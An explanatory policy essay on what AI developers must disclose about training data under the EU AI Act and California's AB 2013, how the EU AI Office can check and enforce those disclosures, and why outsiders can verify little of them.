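# Checking what AI developers say about training: disclosure duties and the limits of outside verification

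## What developers must disclose about training, and to whom

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and companies can build it into many products. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Such a model gets its abilities, and many of its faults, from its training data: web pages, books, code, images, recordings, earlier users' prompts, and text produced by other models. The European Union has required developers to describe this data and how they used it since August 2025. California followed in January 2026. Regulators, business customers, copyright holders and the general public each receive part of this description. Most of them cannot verify it because the developer keeps the data and training records.

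### The parties and the stages of training

The EU's rules are in the AI Act, a regulation that entered into force in August 2024. The Act defines a provider as anyone who develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market, whether for payment or free of charge. Providers based outside the EU have the same duties as those inside it, according to the European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*.

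A downstream provider builds its own AI system on another company's model. Some downstream providers download the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run the model themselves. Others pay to send inputs to the model and receive its outputs through an application programming interface (API), while the model stays on the model provider's servers. These API customers see less of the model than any other business users do.

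The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises providers. National authorities also have supervisory tasks, including some for high-risk systems that one firm builds on another firm's model. Rightsholders (authors, publishers, photographers, record companies) want to know whether a provider copied their work. People whose personal data a crawler may have collected have a similar interest.

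A small European firm might sell recruitment software that ranks applicants by sending their CVs to a hosted language model through an API. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among the high-risk uses of AI, so the firm would have legal duties of its own. Its clients might also ask whether the model learned from CVs scraped off a job board, or whether the training data leans towards one language or one kind of career. The firm did not train the model and cannot inspect the training data, so it would have only a short statement from the provider about where the data came from.

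Training happens in stages, and a disclosure may cover only some of them. The provider first collects data, then filters it and removes duplicates. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text (or image, or sound) across the whole collection. In post-training, the provider adjusts the model with a much smaller body of example answers, human ratings and graded tasks, to make it useful and shape its behavior. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) extends the public summary to all of these stages and to all training data, whether or not the law protects it. The summary does not cover pages that the provider crawled but never used for training, or documents that a finished model looks up while answering a question, unless the model goes on learning from them.

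### The four duties in Article 53

Article 53(1) of the Act sets out the duties in points (a) to (d). The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the provision as it appears in the consolidated text of July 2026.

Point (a) requires the provider to keep up-to-date technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model and how the model performed in evaluations, and to give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. *Annex XI* of the Act sets the minimum contents, including the longest list of data disclosures in these rules: the type and provenance of the data, the methods of curation, the number of data points, their scope and main characteristics, how the provider obtained and selected them, and any measures for detecting unsuitable sources or identifiable biases. The provider must also explain its main design choices and report the computing power, training time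 and energy it used. Providers of models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models on the market, must add details of their evaluations and adversarial testing.

Point (b) concerns the documents for downstream providers. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists their minimum contents. For training data, the list includes only type, provenance and curation methods, and omits quantity, scope, selection and bias. Article 53 also requires that the documents give downstream providers a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own obligations. The recruitment firm could use that wording to argue for more than the annex lists, but the provider could answer that the same sentence protects its trade secrets.

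Point (c) requires the provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs. EU law lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, unless the rightsholder has opted out by reserving that use. The Act does not require the provider to publish its policy.

Point (d) requires the public summary, a "sufficiently detailed" account of the training content on a template from the AI Office.

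These duties have two exceptions. If a provider releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and usage information, points (a) and (b) do not apply unless the model carries systemic risk. Points (c) and (d) apply to all models, including open-source ones. A company that modifies someone else's model so heavily that it becomes a provider itself has to document only its own modification.

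### Who receives what under the Model Documentation Form

Article 53 and its annexes do not prescribe a layout for the documents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides one in its *Model Documentation Form*, which has checkboxes showing whether each item is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Independent experts drafted the voluntary code, dated July 2025, under the AI Office's direction. Not every provider uses the form. Meta refused to sign the Code, as Dehshiri (2025) recounts in *Addressing GDPR's Shortcomings in AI Training Data Transparency with the AI Act*. Providers that don't sign are still bound by the two annexes and must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

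Downstream providers should receive their items without asking, but the authorities receive theirs only on request. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary for the task. The fullest account of a model's training therefore stays with the provider until the AI Office asks for it.

All three groups receive the modality of the training data (text, images, audio, video), its provenance and a general description of how it was curated. For provenance, the provider ticks whichever of six boxes apply: web crawling, publicly available datasets, private datasets from third parties, user data, synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, and data the provider collected by other means. The provenance item has no field for naming any source.

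Only the authorities receive the remaining data items. These cover how the provider obtained and selected the data, including how it acquired the rights to third-party data; the data's amount, subject matter, geography and languages; and the methods for detecting unsuitable material, such as child sexual abuse images or personal data that the provider could not lawfully process, and for dealing with bias. Only the authorities receive the description of the training process and the reasons behind it. The AI Office receives the number of data points to two significant figures, while national authorities receive it to one. Downstream providers also do not receive the item on model authenticity, which is evidence of the model's identity, such as a cryptographic hash of its files or the address of the hosted service.

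The form recommends a length for each description, which gives a rough measure of how much less downstream providers receive than the AI Office. A provider that follows the recommendations writes about 1,400 words on its data for the AI Office, but only the 300 or so on curation also go to the downstream provider. The recruitment firm, whose clients are especially worried about discrimination, does not receive the 200 words on bias.

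Neither the form nor the public template requires a provider to hand over its datasets, the exact proportions in which it mixed them, the names of the rightsholders it licensed from, its data-filtering code or its training logs, so nobody outside the company routinely receives them. The AI Office can ask for information beyond the form, and the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commits signatories to supplying what the Office needs for its tasks.

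### The public summary, field by field

The public summary is the only document in this scheme that rightsholders and ordinary users can read. Every provider must publish one and must use the template, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions. Providers must post the summary on their official website and alongside the model wherever they distribute it, no later than the day the model goes on the EU market.

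Section 1 of the template identifies the provider, the model, any earlier model it derives from and the date it entered the market. For each modality, the provider ticks one of three size ranges for the training data. The ranges for text are under 1 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom. The provider also describes the types of content and the languages covered, and gives the latest date of data collection. It must describe regional or demographic characteristics only if that information is readily available.

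Section 2 lists the sources, and the required detail drops as the sources become more private.

- For publicly available datasets, the provider names and links every "large" one. A dataset counts as large if it supplies more than 3% of all the public-dataset material that the provider used in some modality. The rest get a general description.
- For data under commercial licence, the provider answers yes or no and gives the modality. The European Commission's reason is that the rightsholders are parties to the contracts and already know.
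- Private datasets from other third parties, such as data brokers, need names only if their use is already publicly known. Otherwise a general description is enough.
- For data that the provider crawled itself, it names its crawlers and gives their purpose, the months of collection and the kinds of site they visited. It also describes how they behave at paywalls, at captchas and on sites with a robots.txt file, in which a site owner tells crawlers what to leave alone. A list of domain names follows.
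- For user data, the provider answers whether it trained on interactions with the model and whether it trained on data from its other services, and describes those services.
- For synthetic data, it names the general-purpose models that generated the data if they are on the market, and describes any others.
- A last field takes everything else, for instance digitised paper archives or answers that hired annotators wrote.

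The domain list is the most specific information the template gives rightsholders. Providers rank the domains they scraped by the amount of content taken from each and list the top 10%. Small and medium-sized enterprises list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A large provider that used content from 2 million domains would have to name 200,000 of them. A start-up that used 50,000 domains would name 1,000, since 5% would be 2,500. Small sites will usually fall below the cutoff. For such cases, the Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a given domain, but this is voluntary. The template does not require providers to list individual works.

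In Section 3, the provider describes how it respected opt-outs from text and data mining and what it did to keep illegal content out of the training data. It can also add other information.

The duty to publish the summary began on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it, with fines, since 2 August 2026. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They may leave gaps where the information no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to recover, provided they state and justify each gap. A provider that trains a model further on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change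 is material.

Providers were slow to publish summaries of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. All six have published since. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running tracker by the same Dublin research group, now has 80 summaries and lists another 46 models that, in the group's preliminary view, need a summary but lack one. Its grades range from A+ for the French developer Pleias to mostly C and D for the largest companies. They are somewhat strict because the method treats the template's optional fields as compulsory. The grades rate how clear, complete and usable a summary is. The graders did not have the training data, so a high grade is not evidence that a summary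 is true.

Providers have done worst on the domain list. AI Accountability Lab reviewed 39 summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is typical. In the field for domain names, OpenAI lists kinds of site, including patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals", but no domains. That entry seems inconsistent with the template's instruction.

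### California's AB 2013

California's Assembly Bill 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires disclosure only to the public. It applies to generative AI systems and services that developers have released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 and offer to Californians. The developer must post a high-level summary of its training datasets on its website, covering twelve items. Like the EU template, the summary covers the sources or owners of the datasets, the rough number and the types of data points, the period of collection, and any use of synthetic data. It goes further than the template by requiring the developer to state outright whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, whether it bought or licensed them, whether they contain personal information, and when it first used them. However, the law provides no official template and requires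 neither a list of domains nor a fuller confidential record for a regulator or business customers. The French culture ministry's advisory council on copyright annexed the law's text to its own proposal for the EU template (CSPLA 2024), and the developer xAI has sued to block the law.

### Four kinds of claim and two levels of access

The entries in these documents differ in what it would take to check them, and it helps to sort them by what they assert.

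An inclusion claim is a developer's statement that it used certain data in training. OpenAI makes one when it states that the training data for GPT-5.5 includes text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

Exclusion claims, which state that a developer did not use certain data, depend heavily on wording. OpenAI ticked "No" when asked whether it trained GPT-5.5 on user interactions with the AI model, but ticked "Yes" for interactions with its other products and services, naming ChatGPT and Codex. The first answer seems to rest on a narrow reading of "the AI model", and someone who read only that answer would wrongly conclude that OpenAI did not train GPT-5.5 on user interactions.

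A completeness claim is a claim, often implicit, that the listed sources are all the sources. OpenAI reported using publicly available datasets of text, images, audio and video, but the only large dataset it named was Common Crawl, for text. If the list is complete, no public image dataset supplied more than 3% of the public image data, so OpenAI must have used at least 34 of them. The same applies to audio and video. OpenAI may have used that many, but an outsider cannot tell whether it did or whether it left large datasets off the list.

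A process claim states how the developer obtained or treated the data. OpenAI writes that its crawler "is designed to respect" robots.txt instructions, which is a little weaker than a claim about what the crawler did. The AI Accountability Lab found similar hedges, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may" use a given method to filter illegal content.

Someone checking a claim has either output-only access or inside access. With output-only access, they can send inputs to the model and study its responses, as any API customer can. Inside access means access to any of the training data, code, logs, weights or staff, so it can be partial. For example, a company that downloads an open model has the weights but no direct knowledge of the training data.

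Outputs can sometimes support a claim that a text was used in training, for example when a model recites a long and obscure passage word for word. They are much less useful for checking claims that a text was excluded or that an opt-out was respected. A model's failure to recite a text does not show that the text was absent from training, and outputs do not show whether a page's owner had opted out. Site owners can also check their server logs, which record visits from any crawler that identifies itself but not what the provider did with the pages afterwards.

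| Disclosure item | Kind of claim | Who receives it | Access a check would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of large public datasets | Inclusion; completeness for the list | Public | Outputs may support a single name; inside access for the list |
| Top 10% of scraped domains | Inclusion; completeness down to the cut-off | Public | Inside access to crawl records and data sizes |
| Existence of commercial licences, by modality | Inclusion | Public | Inside access to contracts and data |
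| "No" to training on user interactions | Exclusion | Public | Inside access to data and data-handling logs |
| Respect for opt-outs | Process | Public | Inside access to crawl logs, plus a record of each site's opt-outs at the time |
| Provenance tick-boxes | Inclusion for a ticked box; exclusion for an empty one | Downstream providers; authorities on request | Inside access to data inventories |
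| Curation methods | Process | Downstream providers; authorities on request | Inside access to code and to data before and after filtering |
| How the provider obtained and selected data | Process | Authorities on request | Inside access to contracts, logs and staff |
| Number of data points | Completeness, as a total over all sources | Authorities on request; the public sees a broad range | Inside access to data and training logs |
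| Measures against bias | Process | Authorities on request | Inside access to code and data |
| Exact mix of sources; names of licensors | Inclusion and completeness | Nobody as a matter of routine | Inside access |

Suppose the statement the recruitment firm received has ticks for web crawling, public datasets, third-party datasets and synthetic data, an empty box for user data, and a paragraph saying that the provider removed duplicates and filtered out personal information. The four ticks are inclusion claims, so broad that they would fit almost any large model. The empty box is an exclusion claim, and the paragraph is a process claim. If a client asks whether the model learned from scraped CVs, the firm cannot tell from the web-crawling tick, and it can rely on the sentence about personal information only if the filter worked. For details about the sources, the firm does better to read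 the public summary, which at least has fields for dataset names, languages and dates. The firm itself can only send the model prompts and read the replies.

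## The case that disclosure enforced by a regulator is enough

Under the EU's rules, the recruitment firm does not have to check its supplier's statement, because a regulator can. The AI Office can demand the records behind a disclosure, test the model, request corrections and fine a provider that lied. These powers give providers a reason to tell the truth to everyone, including customers who could never detect a lie. This is in effect the European Commission's position. Tax returns work in roughly the same way. Customers cannot inspect a shopkeeper's books, and the tax authority audits only a few shopkeepers, yet the system collects most of the tax owed.

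A false disclosure is also hard to maintain. A provider that leaves a dataset out of its public summary must also leave it out of the confidential technical documentation, or the two documents will conflict. It must then give the AI Office consistent answers, possibly years later, when the engineers who assembled the dataset and know what was in it may work for a competitor. An outsider who tests the model's outputs has much less evidence to examine than the AI Office does.

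The argument assumes that the regulator will actually look, and that it can recognise a false statement when it does.

### What the AI Office can demand

The main powers are in four articles of the AI Act. The European Commission's pages *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* give their text as of July 2026.

Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over the documentation it keeps under Article 53, plus any additional information needed to judge whether it is complying. For training data, the additional information matters more because the documentation consists mostly of descriptions. The Commission could request dataset inventories, crawler logs, licensing contracts or the code of a filter, as long as it can explain why it needs them. Each request must set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's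 lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible for what they write.

If the answers are not enough, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission's detailed rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), also allow for access to the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and its internal state while it runs. This access may match what the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators were doing.

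Neither text explicitly mentions training data. The list in the implementing regulation is not exhaustive, and providers must give access to every element of the model that the evaluation needs, so the Commission could argue that this includes the datasets. A provider could reply that a dataset is not an element of a model. Article 91 therefore looks like the safer route to training records, although the Commission would be relying on what the provider sends instead of inspecting the records itself. Even full access would settle some questions better than others.

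The Commission gained stronger inspection powers in the summer of 2026, but for a different purpose. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, explains that they cover AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and systems inside very large online platforms. ChatGPT seems to fall in the first group, but it is not clear that the Commission could use its powers over the chatbot to check the training summary of the underlying model.

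Once the Commission has found a problem, Article 93 lets it request that a provider take measures to comply with Article 53, which would presumably include correcting a summary. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary and appropriate. Withdrawing a widely used model over an inaccurate list of domains would be hard to defend as proportionate, so this threat probably adds little in ordinary disclosure cases. The Commission can also make a provider's promises binding, but only promises to reduce systemic risks, so a promise to disclose more about training data would not qualify.

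### The fine for a misleading answer

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a provider that breaches Article 53, ignores a request for information, refuses access to its model, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A provider could therefore be fined under Article 53 for a false public summary, even if the AI Office had never requested information from it.

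A provider that misleads the AI Office risks the full 3%, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for failing to comply with information requests. That figure seems to come from another provision. *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, lists it under Article 99(5), which concerns misleading information given to national authorities and to notified bodies, the organisations that certify some high-risk systems.

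To fine a provider, the European Commission has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and, under its implementing regulation, allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The time limits favour the Commission. It has five years to act from the date of the conduct or, if the conduct is continuing, from the day it ends. Every request for information restarts this period, up to ten years in total. A false summary that stays on a provider's website is arguably continuing conduct, in which case the five years would not begin until the provider corrected or removed it.

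### Who can report a false statement

The AI Office cannot investigate every statement, so it needs people to tell it which ones to examine. The Commission has opened three channels for such reports.

The most general of these, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, takes complaints about AI systems, but its instructions exclude infringements of Articles 53 to 55, which contain all the disclosure duties, so a photographer who believes that a public summary is false cannot report it there.

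Downstream providers have their own way to complain. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which include the duty to publish a summary. The recruitment firm would qualify, but it would have to sign the complaint, give reasons and supply enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. That is difficult for a company that can only send prompts to the model. Often it could offer at most a discrepancy between documents, such as an empty box for user data on its own form when the public summary for the same model reports training on chat logs.

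The firm would also be complaining about a supplier it depends on, and if its product runs on that one company's model, it has a lot to lose by putting its name to the complaint. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that the model provider can obtain access to the file as part of its right of defence, and that the Commission keeps personal data from the file for ten years after closing it.

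The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is the most promising channel, because the people who use it may have seen the data. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that it opened in November 2025 to employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. It accepts anonymous reports and supporting documents through a secure inbox, where the AI Office can ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report. An engineer who knows that a team trained on a dataset missing from the summary can tell the AI Office, which could not discover this by prompting the model.

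For the first eight months, such an engineer had no legal protection against retaliation for breaking a non-disclosure agreement. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered these reports since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission statement quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*. The directive probably gives less protection to engineers who work in California under American contracts, as many at the leading developers do.

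### Why the AI Office will not assess individual works

The lawyers Scannell, Moore and Keaveny (2025) write in *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* that the AI Office can verify whether a provider has filled in the template correctly. The office will not go through the training data work by work, check whether a provider used specific content, or decide copyright disputes.

The preamble to the AI Act makes the same distinction, for sensible reasons. Whether a provider could lawfully copy a particular novel depends on who owns the rights, whether the owner had opted out, and whether an exception applies. National courts decide such questions, and the AI Office would duplicate their job if it ruled on each work. Ruling on each work would also be impractical, since a large web crawl takes in material from millions of owners. And because the template does not require a list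 of works, leaving a particular work out of a summary is not an error.

The scope of "correctly" is less clear. Anyone can see that OpenAI listed no domains for GPT-5.5. To check whether a list of domains is accurate, the AI Office would have to compare it with crawl records, which Article 91 appears to let it request. Declining to assess individual works does not rule out checking a list or a total against the provider's own files, but it is not clear that the office intends to do this routinely.

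The policy is hard on rightsholders in any case. Scannell and colleagues note that rightsholders must prove in a national court that a provider used their work, and that the template gives them no independent way to confirm that the provider respected their opt-out. Rightsholders cannot obtain the evidence themselves, and the regulator, which could, has said it won't look for individual works.

### Compliance before and after enforcement began

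The duty to publish a summary applied for a year before the AI Office could enforce it. This allows a rough comparison of how developers behaved with and without the threat of a fine.

Without enforcement, the leading developers largely ignored the duty. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised three companies for releasing new models without an adequate summary of their training data, even though all three had acknowledged the obligation by signing the Code of Practice. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026) describes a framework for grading summaries that draws on quality management in software development. It is intended both for developers writing a summary and for the Commission when judging whether one is detailed enough.

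They applied it to five published summaries. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and for Apertus, a Swiss model whose summary received top marks throughout. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. The leading developers had still not published summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues argued that if small teams of researchers could produce a summary, well-funded companies could too, and they suspected that the large developers were taking advantage of the year without enforcement.

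According to Maynard, in *EU AI Act training transparency*, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI still had no summary using the template in mid-2026. Maynard attributed the gaps to the later deadline for older models. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest flagship, also had no summary.

Developers published more summaries around the time enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 by 7 August 2026, five days after the AI Office gained its powers. It has since found 80, and the leading developers that had held back have all published at least one. The number of models that seem to lack a required summary also rose, from 20 to 46, so part of the growth in summaries reflects new releases and a wider search.

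The threat of a fine probably contributed to the rush to publish summaries. But a missing summary is about the easiest breach to detect, since anyone with a web browser can notice it, so the rush is much weaker evidence that the threat keeps the contents accurate.

### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, and Wright (2026) of the law firm Fladgate, in *AI Round-Up*, both give that date. It fits Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in an interview that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The news site Forkast wrongly dates the requests to 29 August, three days after the press had reported them.

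The Commission asked more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen, who did not name any company, told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered earlier, informal questions about copyright. The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about security, how they treat outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release.

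The requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine only if it still does not answer, according to Euractiv.

The Commission appears to have made no public finding of a breach and issued no fine by early December 2026. The only reported follow-up concerns safety. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, writes that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent incidents involving their models. It would be unreasonable to expect a fine within three months. Christoph notes that the Commission opened cases quickly under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but none of the early ones led to a fine in the first year.

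The requests may have helped prompt some of the summaries published since August. Only the Commission and the companies know whether the requests have also exposed a false one.

### Whether the AI Office has enough people

Critics doubt that the AI Office can do much more than this with its present staff. Christoph considers the office significantly under-resourced, with a small unit for the most capable models and few outside experts qualified to evaluate them. He cites a report by Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose AI models.

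Virkkunen gave the Commission's figures in a reply to a member of the European Parliament. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, and that most of that unit had technical backgrounds. Pour Demain's 160 staff would all supervise general-purpose models, whereas the 140 includes everyone in the office, which also works on innovation policy. A fairer comparison would count the safety unit plus whoever handles transparency and copyright, but the reported figures do not show how many people that is.

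The office is growing. Forkast reports that it was recruiting about 40 more contract staff, including technology specialists and lawyers, with a deadline in September 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, and that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is now its lead scientific adviser. Abate's role includes model testing and evaluation. Checking a training summary takes other skills, such as reconciling crawl logs with a list of domains or reading licensing contracts, and it is not clear that the office has been hiring for them. Its workload has grown, because the amendments of summer 2026 also made it the supervisor of many AI systems.

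The Commission would answer that it can learn a lot without opening a formal case. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues with providers "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for when dialogue is not enough. This is a reasonable way to use a small staff, because a dialogue takes less work than an investigation. A provider may also explain its data processing more freely to officials who are not yet building a case against it.

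However, the dialogues the Commission describes are about systemic risks, so they do not show that anyone has tested a training summary. They also produce no public result, so the recruitment firm cannot distinguish a supplier whose statements officials have examined closely from one whose statements nobody has read. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three organisations including Pour Demain told EU leaders that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. Their examples were computing power and evaluation results, but the same point applies to training data.

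### How much the fine deters

If a false statement has probability *p* of leading to a fine *F*, the expected fine is *p* × *F*. A provider that considers only money will make the false statement if it expects to gain more than that. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that food labels, which helped inspire these disclosure rules, have run into difficulties in practice. That is a reason to ask how high *p* would have to be to deter false statements.

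Christoph estimates that 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, 3% would be less than €15 million, so the €15 million maximum applies instead.

| Chance that a false statement leads to a fine | Expected fine if the maximum is €9 billion | Expected fine if the maximum is €15 million |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €8.1 billion | €13.5 million |
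| 10% | €900 million | €1.5 million |
| 1% | €90 million | €150,000 |
| 0.1% | €9 million | €15,000 |

Suppose a company of Alphabet's size has trained on a pirated collection of books and could face a claim for €1 billion. Its chance of having to pay is 50% if it discloses the collection and 10% if it leaves it out. Leaving it out therefore saves €400 million on average, and the maximum fine of €9 billion outweighs that saving if *p* is above about 4.4% (€400 million divided by €9 billion). These figures are invented, but they show why the Commission's position is plausible, since a fine this large can deter companies even if the regulator catches few offenders.

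The result depends heavily on two assumptions, though. The first is that the Commission would impose the maximum fine. Article 101 requires fines to be proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and one omitted dataset may not justify the maximum. If the fine were a tenth as large, *p* would have to exceed 44%.

The second assumption is that *p*, the probability of a fine, can reach 4.4%. To impose a fine, the Commission has to examine the statement, find that it is false, and prove intent or negligence. If the chances of these steps are 20%, 25% and 60%, the chance of all three is 3%, and the expected fine is at most €270 million, which is less than the company would gain by lying.

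The middle figure varies most between kinds of claim. It is close to 100% when a summary is missing altogether. It may be very low when a provider falsely states that it did not train on certain data, unless an employee reports it or an official happens to ask for the right file.

Random checks would be a fairly cheap way to raise *p*. If the AI Office picked eight of the 80 published summaries each year and compared part of each with the provider's records, each summary would have a 10% chance of being checked in a given year and a 41% chance of being checked at least once over five years. Providers could no longer assume that their summaries would go unchecked, though a check would not always uncover a false entry.

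The calculation leaves out some consequences that would make providers more careful, such as damage to their reputation and lawsuits from customers. Employees may also refuse to sign statements they know are false. Outright lies may also be less common than the calculation implies because a provider can often get much of the same benefit by being vague. Writing that a crawler "is designed to respect" opt-outs, or naming kinds of website instead of domains, conceals a lot and is less risky than making a false statement.

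The AI Office can at least spot vague disclosures without an inspection. Missing domain lists are the clearest example, and the office could request them now under Article 91 with its current staff.

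## The case that disclosures must be independently checked

If the AI Office obtained every missing list of domains, it would still have to find out whether the lists were accurate. Even an accurate list might not tell a photographer whether a provider had used her pictures, and it might not lead any provider to collect data differently. Judy Hanwen Shen and nine colleagues at Stanford University raise all three problems in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. They favour disclosure but think it is useful only as far as someone can audit and enforce it.

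They describe the problems as three gaps. The specification gap is between a law's aims and the disclosures that would achieve them. The enforcement gap is between what developers must disclose and the means of ensuring they disclose it accurately. The impact gap is between disclosure and any real change in developers' conduct or the public's understanding. Independent checks would mainly narrow the enforcement gap. If a summary is vague, a checker could confirm every sentence and the photographer would still learn nothing more from it.

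### Levels of data transparency

The history of California's AB 2013, which Shen and colleagues trace, illustrates how a specification gap opens. Legislators introduced the bill in January 2024 to help consumers choose between AI products. The California Labor Federation backed it because employers might use AI to evaluate staff and job applicants. Industry groups objected that the bill was vague and would expose trade secrets, so legislators replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and allowed general ranges for the number of data points. Google's statement under the finished law covers all its generative AI services at once. It says that the datasets may include copyrighted material and that some contain personal information, which is of little use to a job applicant.

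To work out what each aim would require, Shen and colleagues sort disclosures into levels:

- **Dataset information (1a)** describes the data: size, sources, filtering, and whether it includes personal or copyrighted material.
- **Supply chain information (1b)** describes how the developer got the data: licences, consent, vendors, contracts and the pay of data workers.
- **Membership access (2a)** lets someone submit a document and learn whether it is in the training data.
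- **Subset access (2b)** provides part of the data, such as a sample.
- **Full access (2c)** provides all the data used in at least one part of training or testing.

AB 2013 and the EU's public summary both stop at level 1. Whether that is enough depends on what the reader wants to know. A random sample is good for judging the make-up of a dataset but almost useless for finding one person's data or one photographer's picture. If an auditor draws 10,000 documents at random and 5% are in Polish, the true share is very likely between 4.6% and 5.4%, however large the collection is. But if the collection holds a billion documents, the same sample has only a 0.001% chance of containing a particular document.

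| Aim | Minimum level | What the law provides | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy: learn whether a model was trained on your personal data | 2a | AB 2013: whether the datasets include any personal information | Someone with the training data; you can test only whether the model reveals your data |
| Copyright: learn whether a developer used your work | 2a | AB 2013: whether the datasets include copyrighted material. EU: large public datasets and top scraped domains | Someone with the training data |
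| Data quality: judge whether the data represent a group of people | 2b or 2c | Mostly general descriptions | An auditor who can draw the sample |

On privacy, Shen and colleagues write that no current policy mandates membership access. That is slightly too strong for the EU, where the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to ask a company whether it is processing their personal data. But a provider may reply that it cannot identify one person's data in a web-sized dataset, and the person cannot check whether this is true.

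AB 2013 requires developers to say whether their training data includes copyrighted material, but a yes-or-no answer is nearly useless to a novelist. Works are copyrighted as soon as they are created, so almost any large text collection includes copyrighted material. The European Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders whether they scraped a given domain. This voluntary disclosure is closer to what the novelist needs, but it covers whole websites rather than individual works. Being able to check whether a particular book was in the training data would not settle whether copying it was lawful either.

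Data quality is more mixed. Level 1 is enough for a reader who only wants to know that the developer used varied sources and filtered them, and a regulator could check the filtering by inspecting the code. Judging whether the data is representative requires seeing the data itself. But Shen and colleagues point out that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because developers can give some examples more weight during training. The recruitment firm would probably learn more about discrimination by running matched CVs through its own software than from any disclosure about data.

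Membership access also requires a definition of what counts as being in the dataset. An inspector who searches for an exact run of words from a novel will miss a translation, a paraphrase or a copy full of typing errors. A developer that trained on a reworded copy could truthfully deny training on the novel if the definition is narrow. An inspector could also wrongly infer that a model trained on a passage because it can reproduce it. Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which language models completed passages word for word without having trained on those exact passages.

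Even with full access, an auditor has to check whether the developer used the data it handed over and whether it handed over everything it used. Shen and colleagues call these precision and recall, and they correspond to inclusion and completeness claims. Recall is much harder to verify because the auditor doesn't know what to look for.

### The comparison with nutrition labels

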